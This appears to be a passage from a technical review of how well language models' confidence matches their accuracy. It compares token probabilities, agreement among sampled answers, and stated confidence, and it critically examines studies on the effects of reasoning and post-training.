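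Step-by-step prompting had no consistent effect across the other models and question sets. It raised ECE from 0.167 to 0.298 in one combination and lowered it from 0.336 to 0.246 in another. Xia and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the answer given the input, but they don't specify how they treat the reasoning text in between, so their figures may not measure quite the same thing as the letter probabilities on MMLU.

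Confidence may also rise less on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, because an explanation can settle the answer without settling its wording.

Xia and colleagues mainly aimed to replace the model's own probabilities. They trained a small text classifier to read a question together with several language models' answers and predict which answers were right. For Llama 3.1 70B on Natural Questions with step-by-step prompting, this lowered ECE from 0.274 to 0.049 and raised AUC from 0.619 to 0.730. The questions and answers therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the answer's probability. The classifier needed 2,000 questions with known answers for training.

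### Confidence along the steps of an explanation

If reasoning makes a model overconfident, its calibration error might grow with each step. Zhao (2026) reports such an increase for Qwen2.5-7B in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*. The model wrote one step-by-step solution to each of 300 school math problems. Zhao calculated a confidence for each step and compared it with whether the final answer was right. ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

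These figures don't show that the model became more overconfident as it reasoned. Zhao averaged the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a step and converted the average ℓ into a confidence c with this formula:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ + 1.5)))

An average log-probability can't be higher than 0, so c can't be higher than 0.818. At the first step, all 300 confidences were between 0.802 and 0.818. The gap between this nearly constant confidence and the 63% accuracy of the final answers accounts for nearly all of the first ECE.

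Zhao notes that average confidence also stayed nearly constant at later steps, while accuracy varied. With confidence still around 0.81, an ECE of 0.312 means that only about half of the solutions with an eighth step had the right final answer. Few solutions were that long (42 or 25, as the paper's tables disagree), and they were probably for harder problems. ECE therefore probably rose because the easier problems dropped out. A better test would follow the same problems through all their steps.

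Whether confidence is too high or too low depends on the run. When Zhao later tested the same model on all 1,319 problems, its accuracy was about 90%, so a constant confidence of 0.81 would have been too low. ECE also depends on the formula used to compute confidence. At the first step, it was 0.133 without the added 1.5, and 0.254 when Zhao used the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Zhao's other experiment is more informative. After each step, the model completed the solution five times from that point, and Zhao measured how much the five answers differed using their entropy:

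H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of completions that end in answer a. H is 0 if all five completions agree, and 0.67 if three end in 12 and two in 15. Zhao then counted how often the entropy rose from one step to the next. The table shows the model's accuracy on the full set of school problems and on 500 harder competition problems.

| Rises in entropy | School math | Competition math |
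|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| One | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| Two | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| Three or more | 63.9% | 9.7% |

Longer solutions have more opportunities for a rise in entropy, and they tend to come from harder problems. But in the run with 300 problems, solutions without a rise were still more accurate after Zhao controlled for length. The total drop in entropy from start to finish did not predict accuracy, which makes sense because a model can also settle quickly on a wrong answer.

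The result was similar for a second model, Mistral 7B, which got 72.3% of the problems right when the entropy never rose and 37.6% when it did. The size of the difference varied between runs, though. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 21.9 points in the first run of 300 problems but between 5.2 and 13.8 points in three repeats with different random seeds. In the first run, 31% of the solutions in which the entropy never rose were still wrong.

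Because the completions start before the solution is finished, they can reveal uncertainty that the answer token no longer shows.

### Models trained to reason

Zhang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, which reasoned only when the prompt led them to. The closest comparison for newer models comes from Welch and colleagues, who tested four open models that answer questions about images, including the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, with and without a request to reason first. The questions covered general knowledge, visual math and university-level subjects. They also had the models identify cat and dog breeds as a control task, because reasoning was unlikely to help with it.

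The ECE of the answer tokens rose in most of these settings, for example from 0.047 to 0.200 for InternVL3-9B on visual math problems. The token probabilities also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where reasoning made the models more accurate. However, agreement among sampled answers remained a reliable indicator of correctness and often became a better one.

A measure that combines accuracy with the usefulness of confidence can hide the problem. On the two tests that required the most reasoning, Welch and colleagues calculated how often a system would give a wrong answer if it withheld the answers with the lowest confidence. Reasoning lowered this error rate, but only because the models made fewer mistakes overall, and their confidence actually became less useful.

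Welch and colleagues then compared the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a version trained to reason without being asked. Ranking got worse again, and by more than when the model was prompted to reason. The overconfidence therefore also occurs in a model that reasons unprompted. But the two versions differ in their training, which can distort the probabilities, so the reasoning text may not account for the whole difference.

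Training can push answer probabilities toward 1 even without an explanation. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened ECE in most model families it tested, because many tuned models put almost all their probability on one option for every question. Mistral models were an exception. ECE was also much higher on tests that require several steps of reasoning than on MMLU, but the tests also differ in difficulty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

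When a model is already close to certain, an explanation can't raise its confidence much, which may be why the increases for GPT-4o were so small. For such a model, the explanation's effect on accuracy matters most. The model's ECE is close to its error rate, so a new model's low ECE on MMLU may only mean that the questions are easy for it.

Discrimination may improve more readily than calibration. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* studied 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The models' probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, but the models that did well gave lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. More accurate models discriminated better, but calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. This comparison is between chat models, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning can weaken discrimination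 within a single model.

The better calibration that Michael and colleagues found in reasoning models doesn't contradict it either. They measured the confidence that models state in words, and the calibration of that confidence can improve even if the probability of the answer token stays close to 1.

The effect on answer tokens in the largest commercial reasoning models still mostly has to be inferred from other models. GPT-4o is the most capable model in the direct comparisons on MMLU, and it was not trained to write a long thinking trace. The evidence on reasoning-trained models comes from much smaller open models. That evidence is good reason to distrust a high answer-token probability after a long trace, but not to assume that the error is as large as it was for Llama 3.1 8B.

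## Calibration measured by agreement among sampled answers

To measure agreement confidence, we ask the model the same question many times and group the responses whose answers mean the same thing. The largest group's answer counts as the model's answer, and that group's share of the responses is the confidence. This measure reflects the range of explanations the model could write, whereas answer-token confidence depends on the one it happened to write.

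Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia 50 times. It writes "Canberra" 20 times, "It's Canberra" 15 times and "Sydney" 15 times. The first two wordings give the same answer, so the largest group has 35 responses and the agreement confidence is 35/50 = 0.70.

Each response contains a newly sampled explanation, so the expected share of responses that end in answer y is S(y), the sum over explanations. Answer-token confidence does not include this sum. In the earlier example where 60% of the explanations favored option A, agreement confidence would be about 0.60, even though answer-token confidence was 0.98 on every run.

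The estimate is noisy when there are few samples. If the true share is 0.70, its standard error is 0.065 with 50 responses and 0.20 with five. Small samples also inflate the largest group's share. When two answers are equally likely, the larger group has an average share of 0.69 with five responses and 0.56 with 50. The responses must also be sampled at temperature 1, because a lower temperature concentrates them on fewer answers.

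### Fifty samples per question

Nakkiran and colleagues used this method to study how explanations and post-training affect calibration. They tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school math), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models).

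Every prompt contained five examples solved in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence, or an explanation followed by the answer. The researchers used explanations only for math. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, for up to 10,000 questions per set, and ran more than 650 evaluations in total.

Equivalent answers had to be grouped together, because confidence comes out too low if "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" end up in different groups. For short and explained math answers, a program extracted the final number or expression and standardized its format. For full sentences, a second language model, Qwen3-14B, extracted the core answer. On the trivia and fact questions, Qwen3-14B also judged which answers meant the same thing.

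The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into separate bins. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses the name Sem-ECE (semantic ECE) for a version of ECE that covers free-form answers.

### Why a base model might be calibrated

Pretraining teaches a model to predict tokens, and its loss contains no term for groups of answers with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain in three steps why a base model can still be calibrated over such groups.

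The argument begins with a theorem: a model is calibrated exactly when no change of a certain simple kind would lower its loss. Suppose the model's answers are right only 60% of the time when its agreement confidence is 0.70. It could then lower its loss by making the most common answer less likely on those questions. The change multiplies the probability of every response z in the largest group by the same factor and rescales the total to 1:

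p′(z) ∝ exp(τ(c)) · p(z) if z is in the largest group, and p′(z) ∝ p(z) otherwise

Here c is the agreement confidence, and τ(c) sets the size of the change at that confidence. A factor of 0.643 lowers the confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 and reduces the average loss by 0.023.

To see why the theorem holds, multiply τ by a small number ε and look at how the average loss L changes as ε moves away from 0:

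dL/dε at ε = 0 is the average of τ(c) · (c − o)

Here o is 1 if the largest group contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. In a calibrated model, o averages c among all questions with confidence c, so this slope is 0 for every choice of τ. The loss is convex in ε, so when the slope is 0, no change of this kind, of any size, lowers the loss. If the model is miscalibrated at some confidence, some τ makes the slope negative, and a small step in that direction lowers the loss.

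Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version of this for neural networks, but nobody has proved it for language models. The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training text. A test built from common human misconceptions would not meet that condition, so poor calibration on it would not contradict the theory.

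Image classifiers trained on a similar loss are often badly overconfident, so the assumption may seem odd. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Classifier developers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new data has started to rise, while language model developers watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

The last step asks when the change is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to end up with fewer "Canberra" answers, it must already adjust the probability of its first token. The new probability of each possible next token t is:

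P′(t) ∝ P(t) · [1 + (exp(τ) − 1) · r(t)]

Here r(t) is the probability that the response ends in the most common answer if the next token is t. The table shows how this works for the first token when the factor exp(τ) is 0.643, assuming for simplicity that each opening is a single token.

| First token | Probability | Chance of ending in Canberra | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 |
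| It's | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

The overall probability of answering Canberra falls from 0.70 to 0.60, as intended. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate r(t) before writing the answer. That is plausible for the capital of Australia, but much less so for a math problem that the model solves in ten written steps, because the opening words of the solution give little information about the final number.

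The theory therefore predicts that a base model is calibrated if, given only the question, it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers, even if it can't identify the right one. Explanations help because they let the model reach answers that it could not have produced immediately, but this can also make the condition fail.

### Results for base models

The results for base models largely matched the prediction. Nearly all of them were well calibrated on all four question sets when they answered without explaining, whether in a word or a full sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model can be wrong most of the time and still be calibrated if its answers vary enough from run to run.

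With explanations, base models were poorly calibrated on both sets of math problems. The same models were calibrated on these problems when they answered immediately, so the math itself was not the cause. Measured by agreement, the base models with explanations were underconfident, whereas in the evidence on answer tokens, explanations tended to make models overconfident.

Suppose a model solves a problem 50 times and reaches the right number in 30 of its solutions. The other 20 end in ten different wrong numbers, with two solutions each. The right answer is by far the most common, but its share, which is used as the model's confidence, is only 0.60. If most problems look like this, the most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time while the average confidence is 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K as a weak plurality that is almost always right.

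Whether 0.60 is too low depends on which answer we are judging. The table compares the model that makes scattered errors with a calibrated model that splits its responses 60 to 40 between two answers.

| | Agreement confidence | One random response is right | The most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing answers, calibrated | 0.60 | 52% | 60% |
| Explanations with scattered slips | 0.60 | 60% | nearly 100% |

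In the second row, 0.60 is exactly the accuracy of a single response. The model is underconfident only about the result of the vote, which is more reliable than any single response. The share therefore underestimates accuracy for someone who uses 50 samples to choose an answer, but not for someone who uses a single response.

The same explanations can make a model look overconfident when we measure confidence by the answer token's probability and underconfident when we measure it by agreement among sampled answers, because mistakes in the solutions show up only when we compare several of them.

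### Testing the theory with small adapters

According to the theory, explanations hurt calibration because they make the answer hard to predict in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training models to predict their own answers. They used five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, each with the three response styles, for 15 combinations.

For each combination, they added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. They trained it on the model's own 50 answers to each question, with all explanations removed. In the explained style, this meant training the model to give immediately the number it would otherwise have reached after reasoning. They kept the model's wrong answers in the training data because the aim was to match its own distribution of answers.

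They then measured on 2,000 held-out questions how far the adapter's predictions q were from the model's actual answer distribution:

gap = average of −ln q(answer | x) − average entropy of the model's answers

The entropy is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, because the model's answers are partly random. A gap of 0 means the adapter has learned the distribution perfectly.

Combinations with a small gap also had a small calibration error. Both were large for the combinations with explanations and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. This last case involved no explanation, yet the model was still poorly calibrated when its answers were hard to predict.

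However, it is only one case out of 15. Most of the correlation comes from the difference between explained answers and the rest, so another effect of explanations could have produced much of it. A stronger test would compare problems that all require explanations but differ in how easily the model can guess its final answer. If the theory is right, agreement should be better calibrated on problems where the answer is easier to guess.

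### A study that found better calibration with explanations

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*. They also sampled many responses per question, but found that explanations markedly improved calibration.

Lyu and colleagues compared five prompting styles. One used examples with only the answer. The other four had the model write reasoning steps in words, a list of subquestions, a program, or a mixture of subquestions and code before answering. The nine test sets covered math word problems, questions that combine several facts, plans for a kitchen robot, and family relationships in short stories. The models included LLaMA and Mistral models and OpenAI's Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each question and style, they drew 40 responses at temperature 0.4.

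They turned the responses into a confidence in three ways. One was agreement confidence. Another was based on entropy, with pₖ as the share of answer k and K as the number of different answers:

entropy confidence = 1 − (−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

The third measure was the share of the most common answer minus the share of the second most common. The three measures can differ greatly. Suppose there are ten different answers and the most common one has a share of 0.50.

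| Other answers | Agreement | Entropy | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.49, eight share 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Nine with equal shares | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Confidence is higher for the near-tie than for the scattered answers when measured by entropy, and lower when measured by the lead. Neither measure estimates S(y), so there is no general reason to expect either to match accuracy.

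All three usually had lower Brier scores than full-sequence confidence, P(True) and stated confidence. For LLaMA 70B, the average score was 0.154 with agreement and 0.252 with full-sequence confidence. Both scores are for the same answers, so accuracy can't explain the difference. In tests with GPT-3.5, three to five samples gave much of the benefit, and the Brier score usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. Needing fewer samples matters because sampling is expensive. With GPT-4, 40 responses in each of the five styles cost between $0.61 and $0.99 per question at the prices of the time.

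Agreement among samples was a poor measure of confidence on the family relationships. GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.443, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored with a confidence of 0.5 for every answer. A score that high means the model often repeated the same wrong relationship across its samples. Taking more samples can't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model makes the error.

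Explanations lowered the Brier score, averaged over the three confidence measures, for every model except LLaMA 7B. The conference version of the paper adds three versions of Olmo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, which didn't show the same improvement. Lyu and colleagues therefore limit the claim in that version to the larger models and the two versions of Mistral 7B.

### Higher accuracy lowers the Brier score

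Explanations also made the models much more accurate, and higher accuracy can lower a Brier score without any change in calibration. If a model is right with frequency a and reports a confidence of a for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is a(1 − a). The table applies this formula to the average accuracies that Lyu and colleagues report for answer-only examples and for reasoning steps in words.

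| Model | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, explained | a(1 − a), answer only | a(1 − a), explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 40.1% | 56.4% | 0.240 | 0.246 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.2% | 66.8% | 0.245 | 0.222 |
| LLaMA 70B | 58.0% | 82.0% | 0.244 | 0.148 |
| Codex | 57.1% | 81.3% | 0.245 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 88.3% | 0.164 | 0.103 |

The last two columns are hypothetical scores for a model that is perfectly calibrated in both styles. They still reproduce the main pattern in the study, with large improvements for large models and none for LLaMA 7B. The 7B model gained 16 points of accuracy, but its accuracy moved from one side of 50%, where a(1 − a) is highest, to the other, so its hypothetical score did not improve. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over nine tests, but it shows that the Brier scores alone are weak evidence that explanations improve calibration.

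Lyu and colleagues report similar trends in ECE, which is better evidence because ECE would be 0 in every cell of the hypothetical case. If a model is overconfident, however, higher accuracy alone may account for part of the drop in ECE.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies used GSM8K and tested a base version of Mistral 7B. But they measured error and confidence differently and used different temperatures, and these differences could explain much of the disagreement.

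The choice of score can reverse the conclusion on the same data. Suppose that when a model answers immediately, its agreement confidence is always 0.30 and it is right 30% of the time. With explanations, its confidence is 0.60 and its most common answer is always right.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.30 | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Explained answer | 0.60 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 |

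Explanations made a model that was perfectly calibrated by ECE much worse on that measure, but they improved its Brier score. Nakkiran and colleagues relied on a form of ECE, and Lyu and colleagues mainly on the Brier score.

The measure of confidence matters too. Lyu and colleagues averaged each prompting style's results over their three measures, so their comparison doesn't show the results for agreement alone.

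Temperature may be the most important difference, because it can affect immediate and explained answers in opposite ways. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and is calibrated, so the more probable answer is right on 70% of such questions. At temperature 0.4, that answer's share of the sampled answers rises to 0.89, but it is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident.

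In a five-step explanation, a model sampled at temperature 1 might take the right step with probability 0.90 each time and a wrong one with probability 0.10. All five steps are then right in 59% of the responses. At temperature 0.4, the probability of taking the right step rises to 0.996, and all five are right in 98% of the responses.

| | Share at temperature 1 | Share at temperature 0.4 | Most common answer is right |
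|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.70 | 0.89 | 70% |
| Explained answer | 0.59 | 0.98 | nearly 100% |

In this example, the immediate answers are calibrated at temperature 1 and the explained ones are underconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for base models. At temperature 0.4, the explained answers have the smaller error, as Lyu and colleagues found. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model. However, the example simplifies how real explanations behave, and a model that consistently prefers a wrong step would become more confident in a wrong answer at the lower temperature.

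Neither study tested this explanation directly. Lyu and colleagues used only temperature 0.4 and suggest that future work examine others. A direct test would run the same base models on the same problems at both temperatures, with and without explanations, and report ECE, Brier score and accuracy for agreement confidence alone.

The remaining disagreement is about how far each result generalizes. Base models at temperature 1 are a clear counterexample to the claim that explanations improve calibration in general, but explanations don't always harm it either. Nakkiran and colleagues tested explanations only on math, and they predict that explanations can break calibration, not that they must. There is no comparable evidence at temperature 1 for the other tasks that Lyu and colleagues tested, such as planning and combining facts.

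### Effects of post-training

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives an early and widely cited result on post-training. On part of MMLU, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. These figures use the token probabilities of all four answer letters, so they don't measure agreement among sampled answers or the effect of explanations, and they cover only one model. But they showed that post-training could damage the calibration produced by pretraining, and later results for tuned LLaMA variants suggested the same.

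Nakkiran and colleagues found similar damage to calibration when confidence was measured by agreement. Many of the post-trained models they studied were miscalibrated, usually overconfident, even when they answered without explaining. With explanations, the post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder competition problems. One likely reason is that errors on easy problems are mostly scattered slips, while on hard problems the model can make the same mistake on most of its attempts.

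Commercial post-training combines several methods, so comparing a base model with a finished product doesn't reveal which of them worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers to instructions, and a version given the same kind of fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

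The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on example answers, unlike DPO, keeps the pretraining loss. However, the comparison covers only one family of small models.

Lyu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Olmo 7B. The average Brier score for agreement confidence rose from 0.202 for the base model to 0.239 after instruction tuning and 0.268 after further training with DPO. Instruction tuning caused more of the increase than DPO did, whereas fine-tuning did little harm in the Mistral comparison. The Brier score also reflects accuracy, so part of the increase may come from worse answers.

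Their results for Mistral 7B show that problem. The instruction-tuned version had a higher Brier score than the base model (0.216 versus 0.183) and a higher ECE (0.174 versus 0.144). But its accuracy, averaged over the five prompting styles, was also 6.5 points lower. If both versions were overconfident, that drop alone could have raised ECE by more than the observed 0.030.

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models directly how likely an answer was to be right, the instruction-tuned models were also significantly worse calibrated than the base models. This held for all three ways of asking, with or without the chat format. The researchers conclude that post-training is the root cause of the worse calibration.

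Post-training can also account for calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a question and bases the credit for each on its correctness and its agreement with the others. This training changes how often the model gives each answer, and therefore its agreement confidence, whereas many earlier methods train a model to state its confidence more accurately and leave its answers largely unchanged.

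## Confidence that models state in words

Measuring agreement takes many responses per question, but asking the model to state how likely its answer is to be right takes only one. This stated confidence doesn't require log-probabilities, so it also works with closed reasoning models. It can still vary when an explanation has pushed the probability of the answer token close to 1.

A model generates a stated confidence such as "85%" the same way it generates the answer, as ordinary text. Nothing in this process ties the number to the model's token probabilities or to how often the model would repeat the answer.

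### Ways to ask

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, also asked for a confidence at every step, and for five guesses with a probability for each. On multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues had models state a probability for every option, then rescaled the numbers to add up to 1. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, offered ten ranges with a phrase for each, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

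The prompt can ask for the confidence before or after the explanation. Finlay and colleagues show that these are estimates of two different probabilities. With x as the question, e as the explanation and y as the answer, they are:

confidence before = P(right | x)

confidence after = P(right | x, e, y)

The two are linked by a sum over every explanation and answer the model might write:

P(right | x) = Σ P(e, y | x) · P(right | x, e, y)

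Suppose a model solves a problem on 60% of its attempts. Its confidence before reasoning should be 0.60. After reasoning, its confidence might be 0.80 on half the attempts and 0.40 on the other half, but the average should still be 0.60. If the average rises to 0.85, the model's confidence is miscalibrated before reasoning, after it, or both. This applies only if the confidence stated before reasoning is about the answer the model will reach after reasoning, not one it would give immediately.

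Finlay and colleagues used the distinction to train models that state both figures. During training, a model attempts each problem several times. Its reward is higher the closer the first figure is to the share of attempts that succeeded, and the closer the second figure is to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. To test whether this pairing matters, they trained other models with the two targets swapped. The table shows the ECE of the second figure for the 30-billion-parameter model.

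| Test | Matched targets | Swapped targets |
|---|---|---|
| Math, as in training | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| Hard facts (SimpleQA) | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each test, so it can't explain the gaps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the swapped targets gave slightly better results on math and worse results on the other three tests. That model used its reasoning to update its confidence only slightly. On the three tests unlike its training problems, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

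*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering, across closed and open models. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and better at predicting which answers were right, though the gains were usually modest. They were largest in math, where a written solution probably gives the model the most to check.

### Eleven models on six tests

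Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning they published their analysis plan in advance. On five of the six tests, the prompt asked for reasoning, then an answer, then a confidence. On the sixth, HaluEval, models judged answers that the researchers supplied, about half of which were false. Overall, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The table averages the published figures for the eleven models on each test.

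| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| School science (SciQ) | 96% | 91% |
| SAT reading passages | 94% | 82% |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% |
| Law school logic puzzles (LSAT) | 59% | 84% |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% |

The plain averages of these rows are 73% and 80%, so the headline figures must use a different weighting of the tests. The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the rest.

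Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. LifeEval shows it most clearly because the researchers could change the difficulty without changing the kind of question. When a guess had to be within one year of the true age at death, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In the extreme case, a model that always states 80% is overconfident on any test where it scores below 80% and underconfident on any test where it scores above. Average overconfidence therefore depends partly on the choice of questions.

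On LifeEval, the reasoning models had a much lower ECE than the chat models (0.037 compared with 0.150), and their stated confidence correlated more closely with the actual probability of being right (0.94 compared with 0.48). Part of this advantage may come from memory, because the correct probabilities come from public US actuarial tables. About 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3, showed strong signs that the model knew specific values. When the researchers kept only responses without any such signs, the ECEs were 0.044 for the reasoning models and 0.133 for the chat models. That left at most 45 questions each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had 692 and an ECE of 0.037, so memorization can't account for the whole difference.

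It is less clear that long reasoning explains the LifeEval result. The study classifies the two Claude Sonnet models as reasoning models, but they got only 42% and 45% of the logic puzzles right, not far above most of the chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it classifies as a chat model, got 97%. The Sonnet models therefore probably answered without a long thinking trace, while Gemini 2.5 Flash probably used one. If so, the LifeEval result compares two groups of models that differ in many ways, and doesn't isolate the effect of a trace.

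Many stated numbers are also coarse. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval responses, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to math problems from three small open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers. The clustering continued after they trained one of the models with a reward for calibration. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

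### Why the researchers changed their token analysis

Michael and colleagues had planned to compare the calibration of stated confidence with that of token probabilities. They changed the analysis because the models reasoned before answering, and reasoning that names an answer strongly biases the later probability of that answer's token. Welch and colleagues tested this effect by masking answers.

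In a limited comparison on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE. The comparison covers only answers that follow reasoning, so it doesn't show which measure would be better calibrated for immediate answers.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Mei and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become more overconfident when they reason longer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) make similar claims, while Yoon and colleagues find that reasoning improves calibration. But the four studies varied the amount of reasoning in different ways, and one didn't measure confidence in the model's own answers.

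| Study | Models | Questions | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five tests, from school science to hard facts | Low, medium or high reasoning effort |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Experts' ratings of climate and cancer evidence | Limit of 0 to 24,576 thinking tokens |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 trick questions | Four prompts, from no reasoning to several approaches |
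| Yoon and colleagues | Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts | Trivia, facts and difficult multiple choice | Type of model, and edits to the reasoning text |

Mei and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion. Averaged over the five tests, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort, and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence must have risen by about 5 points, less than their accuracy did. But on SimpleQA, accuracy barely improved and ECE rose.

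Their other evidence comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, ECE rose with more reasoning, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because only wrong answers were selected, accuracy is zero and ECE equals the average confidence, so any increase in confidence counts as worse calibration. The result shows that persistent errors become harder to spot with more reasoning, but it leaves out the questions where more reasoning led to the right answer.

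Lacombe and colleagues removed the confidence label that scientists had attached to a statement, such as "medium confidence", and had the model guess it. They call the model overconfident when its guesses are higher than the scientists' labels. On climate statements, this excess grew from 6% without thinking to 21.3% when the model could think for up to 384 tokens. But a model can guess "high confidence" and still be unsure that this was the scientists' label. The study therefore shows that reasoning can bias a judgment about evidence, but not that it makes stated confidence in an answer less accurate.

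Hiremath and Hiremath propose a mechanism they call hypothesis lock-in. In their account, the model settles on an answer early, and all its later reasoning is conditioned on that answer, so the reasoning mostly supports it. Confidence grows as the text becomes more consistent, but the chance of being right doesn't change. Their data don't support this well. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most extensive reasoning, so the model often did reach a better answer. The gap between average confidence and accuracy also fell, from 0.49 to about 0.25. They report ECEs between 0.015 and 0.104, which is impossible because ECE can't be smaller than that gap. Only 42% of the study's responses were usable.

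Yoon and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base models, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. They report identical figures for two of the reasoning models, probably by mistake, which puts six of those comparisons in doubt. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the remaining improvements. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart, yet had a lower ECE (0.209 versus 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 versus 0.643).

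They then edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it state its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning text | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
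| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the text contained only the steps that supported the final answer, ECE was as bad as with no reasoning, even though accuracy was slightly higher than with the complete text. Calibration improved mainly because the complete text included the alternatives the model had considered. This fits part of the lock-in idea, since one-sided reasoning left the model overconfident, but it also shows that reasoning doesn't have to be one-sided.

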